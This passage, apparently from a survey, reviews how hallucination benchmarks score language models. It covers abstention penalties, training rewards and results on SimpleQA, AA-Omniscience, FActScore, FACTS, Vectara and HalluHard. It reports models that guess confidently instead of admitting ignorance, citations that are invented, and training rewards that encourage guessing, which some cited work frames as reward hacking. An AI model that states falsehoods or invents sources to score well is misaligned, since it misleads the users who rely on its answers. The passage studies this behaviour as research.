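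Ten benchmarks are also a small selection. HELM alone contains hundreds of tests, including one on social bias in which "unknown" is often the correct answer. The focus here is on these ten because developers focus on them too. Google and OpenAI, for example, reported their own models' results on several of them.

### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule would affect whether a developer adopts a method that reduces hallucination. The method was the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. They ran it on four commercial models with the SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning any scoring rule (a closed rubric) and then stating the rule.

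The table gives the model's score without the check before each arrow and its score with the check after it.

| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Net score, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
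| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it removed many wrong answers. Under the open rubric, the check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models scored below zero without it.

The second column of scores shows that the check also raised every net score under the closed rubric, where the models were not told about the penalty. This complicates the case for open rubrics, because penalising errors is enough to make the check look good, whether or not the question states the penalty.

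The gains in the third column also need careful interpretation. When the rule told the models never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Accuracy stopped falling because the models no longer abstained. This fairly represents a model that adapts to instructions, but it doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

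The open rubric changed the models' behaviour. When told that abstaining would earn half the credit of a correct answer, GPT-5 raised its net score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4 raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude adjusted in the opposite direction. It normally abstained more than the others, but when told to guess, it got nine more answers right per hundred, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly.

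### Whether scoring explains why hallucination persists

The experiment shows what a developer would choose if accuracy were all that mattered, but not that any developer made that choice. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but don't separate the two empirically.

Scoring could affect a model in two ways. Developers may use a benchmark, or the same kind of scoring, as the reward in training, or they may use benchmark results to decide which version to release. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that reforming benchmarks directly affects the release decision, but affects training only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

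There is good evidence that the scoring rule used in training affects how often a model guesses. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles. Each copy received 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", but the penalty for an error differed between copies. The copy with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. The settings were otherwise nearly identical, so the reward must account for most of the difference.

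They repeated the experiment with a larger model and difficult competition mathematics. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from their results, show why nobody can call one of these models the most reliable without qualification.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Points per 100 problems if an error costs 1 | Points per 100 problems if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
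| 0 | about 88% | 11.4% | 77 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 60 | 35 |

The penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors with almost no drawback. The penalty of 10 made the model abstain on 34% of the problems, many of which it could have solved. Someone checking homework would probably prefer the model trained with no penalty to this one. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained every time.

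The evidence that leaderboards determine which models companies release is weaker. Kalai and colleagues note that SimpleQA's creators did not intend accuracy to be its main result, but that it is often used that way, and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. But OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor because it abstained much more. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which abstained the most and got the fewest questions right of the four models in the experiment. The incentive to guess is real, but both companies evidently accepted a lower score, so developers can resist it, at least on a test that people already associate with hallucination.

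### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Announcing a penalty for errors mostly doesn't stop models from guessing, although one might hope it would if they guess only because they have adapted to accuracy-based scoring. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models school mathematics, medical and science questions, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

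Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and asked the models how confident they were. Neither the stated confidence nor the rate of abstention changed much. They then discarded any answer whose stated confidence was below L/(1 + L). On HLE, at penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models listed, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models had not used in deciding whether to answer. But all ten still scored below zero, so their stated confidence was also too high.

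These results look worse than those of Kalai and colleagues, whose four models generally abstained more as the threshold rose. However, the models, prompts and questions differ. A missing fact about an obscure vice-president may be easier to notice than a faulty step in a calculation, though none of these experiments tested that.

Models can also abstain more for reasons that have little to do with the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

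In another test, Moon gave each model a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Some larger models did better on this test, but even they barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers. Moon tested no model above 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

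Training a model to follow thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained one of the models at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 75%. It answered about 1% of the questions, but more than 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. A developer who had tested only the first wording would have thought the model extremely cautious.

These findings do not refute the incentive explanation. A model long trained to answer everything may well keep doing so when a prompt changes the rules, which is how Mohamadi and colleagues interpret their results. But the findings mean that adding a sentence about scoring to a benchmark would not make models more honest unless developers also trained them for the new score.

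As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users outside tests hardly ever say how confident a model should be before it answers. Someone who asks about a drug dose expects the model to work out that an error would be serious. A model could do very well on open-rubric tests and still be bad at judging how serious an error would be. Closed-rubric tests with suitable penalties could measure this ability, but someone would have to decide how harmful each error is.

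### Benchmarks with error penalties

Some testers have begun to penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues took a net score, which subtracts points for wrong answers, from Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, also subtracts points for wrong answers.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests systems on financial research tasks, deducts points for hallucinated claims. It counts a claim as hallucinated if nothing in the record of the system's work supports it and an outside source contradicts it. Over 230 questions, the deductions moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from first place to fourth and GPT-5.6 Sol from fifth to first. DeepSeek lost 7.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.3, though the differences between neighbouring places may not be significant.

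Such tests still have to define abstention, which is harder when a model carries out tasks than when it answers questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether models refrain from actions they shouldn't take. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the model took no critical action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. Giving these runs full credit would raise Kimi K2.5's score by 24 percentage points and noticeably change the ranking of the 17 models.

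These are mostly new tests or additional scores. OpenAI's complaint was about the established benchmarks, and its proposal depends on changing those.

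## Tests of factual recall

A test of factual recall gives a model short questions with web search switched off. Each question has one right answer, so a grader can sort the replies into right, wrong and declined. TruthfulQA covered popular myths, which appear many times in training text. The newer tests cover facts that few people write down, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna, Kalai and colleagues' example, was vice president. These are closer to the rare facts in the singleton theorem.

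### SimpleQA

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They collected its 4,326 questions in three steps:

1. A hired writer composed a question and its answer, then looked at four replies from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If all four were right, the writer had to think of a different question.
2. A second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept it only if the two agreed.
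3. A third person answered a random 1,000 of the questions and disagreed with the key on 5.6% of them. After looking into these cases, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the test was faulty.

One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. A language model grades the replies:

| Grade | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Correct | "Wout Weghorst" |
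| Incorrect | "Virgil van Dijk", or "Weghorst, and I think Van Dijk, but I'm not sure" |
| Not attempted | "I don't know" |

The hedged reply counts as incorrect because part of it contradicts the answer key. This rule is strict, but a more lenient one would let a model list several names and get credit for one of them.

GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. These figures are a poor guide to how often it misleads ordinary users, because the test excludes questions that the models found easy. If a model got 900 of 1,000 questions right, a test that kept the 100 it missed and 50 of the others would put its accuracy at 33%. The questions were also checked only against OpenAI's models, so the test may be slightly harder for those models than for their competitors.

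In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Lukas Haas and colleagues at Google reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, compared conflicting sources, and corrected or removed wrong answers in the answer key. They also gave the grading model better instructions. An error in the key makes a correct answer look like a hallucination. A 3% error rate in the key hardly matters for a model that scores 38%, but it could decide the order of two models that both score above 90%.

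Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new version with an F1 score of 55.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Google made both the test and the top-scoring model, which calls for some caution, but the questions and answers are public, so competitors can repeat the test.

When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the only SimpleQA Verified result it reported was the model's accuracy, 72.1%. That figure doesn't show how many of the remaining questions the model declined rather than answered wrongly. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment with the original SimpleQA, the model declined only about 1% of the questions.

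### PersonQA and the o3 episode

PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house test of publicly available facts about people. When OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) showed that both hallucinated more often on PersonQA than the older o1.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
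| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI did not give the denominator of the hallucination rate, but it is presumably all questions, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA results. If so, o1 declined about 37% of the questions and o3 about 8%.

OpenAI said it expected o4-mini's result, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It said o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The results are consistent with this explanation. Per hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. On a test that subtracts a point for each error, o3 would score 26 and o1 31.

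That doesn't explain why o3 was so much more likely to answer, and OpenAI wrote that more research was needed. Song and colleagues found that rewarding models for solving problems makes them abstain less, which suggests one cause. The independent research group Transluce also suspected reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training for outsiders to check.

Outsiders can't rerun PersonQA either, and its results seem to shift from one system card to the next. OpenAI's February 2025 card for GPT-4.5 listed o1 with an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 20%, both higher than the April figures. GPT-4.5, a very large model that does not reason step by step before answering, had an accuracy of 78% and a hallucination rate of 19%.

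OpenAI's next reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, improved modestly on o3, which suggests that many people oversimplified when they took the episode as a sign that reasoning models hallucinate more. In the GPT-5 system card, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. Gpt-5-thinking-mini improved on o4-mini far more by declining half the questions. Of the reasoning models released since then, some have improved and others have got worse.

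### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test that penalises errors from the start. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and engineering.

A program based on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because the answer is a fact about one web page rather than about Python. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the researchers also tried them on models from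 several companies.

Each question follows an instruction to answer only if confident and a statement that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. This is vaguer than an open rubric because it doesn't give the size of the penalty.

AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade, partially correct, to SimpleQA's correct, incorrect and not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and 25 is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table is graded as not attempted.

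The main score is the net score, which is right answers minus wrong answers as a percentage of all questions, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

Only three of the 36 models in the first results scored above zero, so a program that abstained every time would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

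No model led in every field of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software and the humanities, Grok 4 in health and science, and GPT-5.1 in business. General ability did not reliably predict a model's score either. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored well on the company's broader intelligence index but badly on this test, whereas the older Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite.

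### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

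The table shows some of the results. Where the company published only two of the figures for a model, the others are calculated from those two. The three shares in a row may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Version and date | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
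| GPT-5 (high) | 1, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5.5's 86% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. In April 2026, it had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, and a main score of 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results. The difference between these figures gives 37 wrong answers per hundred questions, which is 86% of the 43 it did not answer correctly. The model therefore rarely declined to answer when it lacked the correct answer.

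Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 is the highest in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results at the start of November 2026. Carbon lost most of its points by declining questions. Of its answers that the grading model marked as fully right or wrong, about 93% were right. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. That reading is a little unfair, although anyone who needed an answer to a declined question would still have had to look elsewhere.

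Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' own measure, at 4%. The related model Carbon had a rate of 11%, although the Tom's Hardware headline also calls it the model least likely to hallucinate. But Argon was not among the top three on the main score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

From November 2025 to September 2026, the best accuracy on version 1 rose from 39% to 67%, but the tendency to guess did not fall steadily. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 7 points, but it answered more often when it was uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. It gave about two more right answers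 and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, so its main score did not change. The two Gemini 4 models show that a leading model can be far more cautious.

Some of the change may come from the grading. Artificial Analysis has used three different grading models, the latest since August 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a main score of 40, and a blog post from the same month put its hallucination rate at 48%. The September figures imply a score of about 43 and a rate of 63.6%, although the test was still version 1. The new grader is a likely reason but may not be the only one. Anthropic's system sends some questions to a different model because it flags them as unsafe, and a change in how often this happened would also affect the results.

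Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its general intelligence index, where accuracy is worth 10 of the 100 points and one minus the hallucination rate is worth 5. With this weighting, an additional correct answer can lower a model's score. With 68 right and 22 wrong answers per hundred, Fable 5.1 earns 6.8 points for accuracy and about 1.56 for the hallucination rate, or 8.36 in total. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had declined, it would earn 6.9 and 1.45, or 8.35. The correct answer shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, which raises the rate even though the number of errors stays at 22. The effect is tiny, but a developer who wanted the highest index would have no reason to want that extra correct answer. The main score doesn't have this problem because its denominator includes all questions.

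### Whether larger models know more or abstain better

Larger models clearly know more. Whether they are better at declining is easiest to see by comparing small and large models from the same company. Wei and colleagues' original SimpleQA results include three such pairs:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Right, share of attempts | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
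| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 91% | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 1% | 39% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 63% | 29% | 11% | 69% |
| o1-preview | 43% | 48% | 9% | 47% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5% | 20% | 75% | 21% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 37% | 40% | 39% | 48% |

In every pair, the larger model gave at least four times as many correct answers and was right more often when it attempted an answer. But the larger o1 and Claude models were worse at declining questions they couldn't answer, and GPT-4o was not meaningfully better at this than its smaller version. The larger GPT-5 model was also worse at declining. When gpt-5-thinking didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 89% of the time instead of declining, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

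A plausible reason is that larger models have partial information about more subjects, so they more often have something to base a guess on, like the model with some knowledge of Māori in OpenAI's example.

Wei and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. All of them overstated it, but the larger model in each OpenAI pair was better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had likewise found that larger models judged their own answers more reliably. Larger models seem better at estimating whether their answers are correct, but they don't decline to answer more often as a result.

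Open models allow a more direct comparison because their developers publish the number of parameters. Artificial Analysis finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy among these models, but larger ones don't consistently get a better main score. In 2025, Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because it guessed less. Its hallucination rate was 51%.

Hallucination rates can differ between developers by much more than model size would explain. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post, cites rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. The post concludes that size is the wrong goal. The comparison can't establish this, because the two models come from different companies and were trained differently, and because Gemini 4 Carbon combined high accuracy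 with a low hallucination rate.

At the other extreme, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in a mid-2026 copy of Artificial Analysis's version 1 results. It has only about a billion parameters and presumably declined to answer nearly every question. How often a model declines seems to depend mostly on how its developers trained it, and much less on its size.

### From test questions to ordinary use

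The rates in these tests come from questions that experts would find hard. A buyer can learn something from an AA-Omniscience question about coal coke about how a model behaves when it lacks a fact, but not how often users will ask for such facts. Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their groupings of models to easier or harder questions.

Changes in a test's difficulty also make scores hard to compare over time. When Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions for version 1.1, most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed. Fable 5.1's scores were slightly higher on the new version, but this doesn't show that the model improved or that the two versions are equally hard.

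Published questions can leak into training data. OpenAI put SimpleQA and its answers online in 2024, so later models may have trained on them, and SimpleQA Verified reuses the same public questions. A model that has memorised the answers will score well without being any more reliable on other subjects. Partly for this reason, Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1 of its test differed by only 0.2 points on average. The public questions had only just appeared, so this result is useful as a baseline, and a gap that opened later would be a sign of leakage.

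Answer keys also go out of date. SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that wouldn't change, but a source can still correct a date or a death toll. AA-Omniscience's answers are more likely to go out of date because it favours recent sources in fields such as tax and software, where a new law or release can change the answer. Naming the year or software version in the question helps, because otherwise a model that gives the new answer to an old question would count as hallucinating.

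The biggest difference between these tests and ordinary use is web search. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38% without it. Some of the gain could come from finding the test's published answers, but most of the facts are also on ordinary websites. The score without search greatly overstates how often a chatbot that searches before answering would get such questions wrong.

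Recall still matters when search is available, because the model has to decide when to search and what for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that can't recall this meaning might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages.

A model with good recall may not use evidence well, either. Google claims that Carbon is better than Argon at keeping unsupported claims out of its responses, as Tom's Hardware reports, yet Argon has the lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Both can be true, because a model may avoid stating false facts from memory but still make claims that a document it was given doesn't support.

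## Tests of long answers, source-based answers and conversations

A short answer, such as the footballer's name "Wout Weghorst", can be marked right or wrong, but most chatbot answers are paragraphs. If a paragraph has nine true statements and one false one, marking it right ignores the error, and marking it wrong gives it the same grade as an entirely false answer. Researchers therefore usually split a long answer into individual claims and grade each one.

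### Counting claims

*FActScore* (2023) set the pattern with biographies. It calls its units atomic facts, meaning short statements that each contain one piece of information. A program splits the answer into atomic facts and looks each of them up in a chosen source, usually Wikipedia. The score is

supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

and a model's overall score is the average over the people it was willing to write about.

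Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and studied in Paris. She discovered polonium, won three Nobel Prizes and died in Geneva." An encyclopedia supports the first three of these five claims, but Curie won two Nobel Prizes and died in the French Alps, so the biography scores 60%.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built on open models, lists three assumptions behind this method: that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. The first is doubtful even in the Curie example, because she discovered polonium with her husband and a strict grader might want him mentioned. The second is a more serious problem, because falsely saying that a living person had a criminal conviction would lower a biography's score by as much as getting the person's birthplace wrong.

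A model can also raise its score by saying less. The model would score 100% if it left out the prizes and the place of death, or even if it wrote only that Curie was born in Warsaw. *FActScore* acknowledges this and leaves recall (how much of the relevant information an answer includes) to later work.

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind took it up in 2024 with LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers on many subjects, and SAFE, a program that grades the answers. SAFE works in three steps:

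1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "She died in Geneva" becomes "Marie Curie died in Geneva".
2. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query, five times in all.
3. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

To stop short answers from winning, they added a recall term. Let S be the number of supported claims, n the number of all claims, and K the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want. Precision is S/n, recall is S/K (with a maximum of 1), and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. For the biography, with K set at 5:

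| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 3 | 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the three true ones | 3 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Only the birthplace | 1 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| Ten claims, four of them false | 6 | 4 | 60% | 100% | 75% |

The one-line biography no longer has the highest score. But the last row, which contains four false statements, ties with the second, which contains none.

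Until an answer reaches K supported claims, F1@K equals 2S/(n + K), and an extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model scoring 75% therefore raises its expected score by adding any claim with a more than 37.5% chance of being right. This threshold never exceeds 50%, the threshold under a rule that deducts one point per error. The recall term therefore counters one bad incentive but creates a mild version of another, the reward for guessing.

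Results in *HalluLens* (2025) show how much F1@K scores depend on K. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, which implies roughly 39 supported claims per answer. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, 95.0. Its score was 66.4 when K was 178, which was still the highest. Testers also ask for long answers directly. *FactAlign* (2024), which trained models to write more factual long answers, followed SAFE in asking for as many details and examples as possible in every prompt. Few users do that, so the models probably wrote longer answers than they normally would.

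Leading models now make few errors on LongFact. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking with browsing had a hallucination rate of about 1% on two LongFact sets and on FActScore's biographies. The rate is presumably a share of all claims, as is usual for these tests. When OpenAI tested seven models without browsing, their rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts, but from 3.7% to 37.7% on the biographies.

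The same gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly. Each SimpleQA question requires one obscure fact, whereas a page about a well-documented concept can leave out obscure facts and will mostly contain what is common in the model's training text. A model can therefore have a 1% error rate per claim and still lack a great deal of knowledge.

### Answers from a supplied document

Checking claims against a source works only if the source covers them. Other tests avoid this problem by giving the model a document and asking it to use nothing else, as the early summarisation studies did.

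Google's *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens, each with a request that calls for a long response. Model judges first disqualify responses that don't fulfil the request, so a model can't score well by writing one safe sentence. They then accept a response only if the document supports all of it. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that the benchmark has 1,719 examples, about half of them private, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash led at the time with a score of 83.6%.

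The failure rate on this test is the share of responses with at least one unsupported claim. If each response has 20 claims, and each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, about 82% of responses (0.99²⁰) will pass. A failure rate of one in six on this test may therefore reflect much the same behaviour as a 1% error rate on LongFact.

The people who wrote the requests had instructions to avoid anything that needed creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. The test therefore measures mainly faithfulness to the document, but it excludes many tasks a lawyer or analyst would want done with one.

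In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added the test to a larger FACTS suite, with new parts for recall from memory, use of search, and questions about images. The suite has 3,513 examples. InfoQ (2026) reports that the competition site Kaggle holds the private ones and runs the models itself, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers. The overall score is the average of the four parts. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8. It scored 69.0 on documents and 46.1 on images, so it must have averaged about 80 on the other two parts. Because scores can differ this much between parts, the overall score is of little use to a buyer who wants a program to read contracts.

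*The FACTS Leaderboard* explains that Google kept the old prompts for the document part but replaced the judge models. On those prompts, Gemini 3 Pro scored almost 15 points lower than the much weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash had under the earlier judges. Stricter judges are the most likely explanation, since Google's models are unlikely to have become that much worse at reading. Newer models may also write longer responses, with more to get wrong.

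Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems, has run a summarisation test, the *Leaderboard Comparing LLM Performance at Producing Hallucinations when Summarizing Short Documents*, since 2023. Its detection program, HHEM, compares each summary with the source, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags. In April 2025 the rates were 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.8% for o3-mini-high and 1.2% for GPT-4.5. The test uses about a thousand documents, so the last two rates represent about eight and twelve flagged summaries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Vectara also lists how often each model produced a summary and how long the summaries were. Both matter because a program that only copied the first sentence of each article would have a hallucination rate of zero.

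Rates near 1% leave little room to tell models apart. *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, by Awadallah and Mendelevitch, announced a new version almost two years after the first. The company increased the number of articles from 1,000 to over 7,700 and included longer and more complex texts. A higher rate on the new set doesn't mean that a model has become worse, so anyone who quotes a "Vectara score" needs to give its date.

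Another of the company's projects shows how much hallucination rates can differ when the judge and tasks change. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, a model judge that sees examples of hallucinations marked by people. The team developed it because of limitations in current detectors. Using FaithJudge and a different mix of tasks, the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates of 12.5% for o3-mini-high and 11.9% for GPT-4.5. These are about 16 and ten times their respective rates on the April leaderboard, where o3-mini-high had the lower rate of the two.

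A model can do well on source-based tests and badly on tests of recall, because a source-based prompt contains the answer and the model only has to stay close to it. o3-mini-high, a successor of o1-mini, did at least as well on Vectara's short documents as GPT-4.5, a far larger model that knew much more. o1-mini had done badly on SimpleQA, which tests recall. A model that knows a lot may also lose marks for adding true details that aren't in the document.

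### Conversations with citations

In ordinary use people ask follow-up questions, and the model's earlier answers become part of its prompt. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested such conversations with 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model, acting as the user, read the conversation and asked two follow-up questions. Except in programming, every prompt to the tested model included an instruction to cite a source for its factual claims.

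The judge extracts claims that come with a citation and checks whether the cited source exists, with the details as given, and whether it supports the claim. It can open whole pages and PDFs, while SAFE reads only search-engine snippets. One of the paper's examples is a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but SimpleQA's questions were meant to have answers that would not change, so the claim counts as a hallucination.

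To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited fields and judged five randomly chosen claims per response. For programming, they judged all 200 conversations and counted a whole response as hallucinated if it contained any invented package, function or installation command. The first three columns below therefore show the share of claims that were hallucinated, the fourth shows the share of responses, and the average mixes the two. In cells with an arrow, the first figure is without search and the second is with search.

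| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% | 77.1% |

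(HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives about 30% for both models with search, which is right for Claude but too low for GPT-5.2.)

The judge applies strict rules and fails a true claim if its citation has the wrong year or page, so these figures don't mean that Opus 4.5 is wrong about most things when it can't search. In one case the judge rejected a reference because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. That error matters to someone who has to file the citation in court, but probably not to someone who only wants to understand survival analysis.

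Search made two of the results slightly worse, GPT-5.2-thinking's in law by 2.1 percentage points and Opus 4.5's in coding by 3.3. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so either difference could be due to chance. Search helped a great deal in most of the other comparisons, but many errors remained, and these need explaining.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting this from the total leaves the claims that had a sound reference but went beyond what it supports:

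| Model, research questions | Wrong or invented reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

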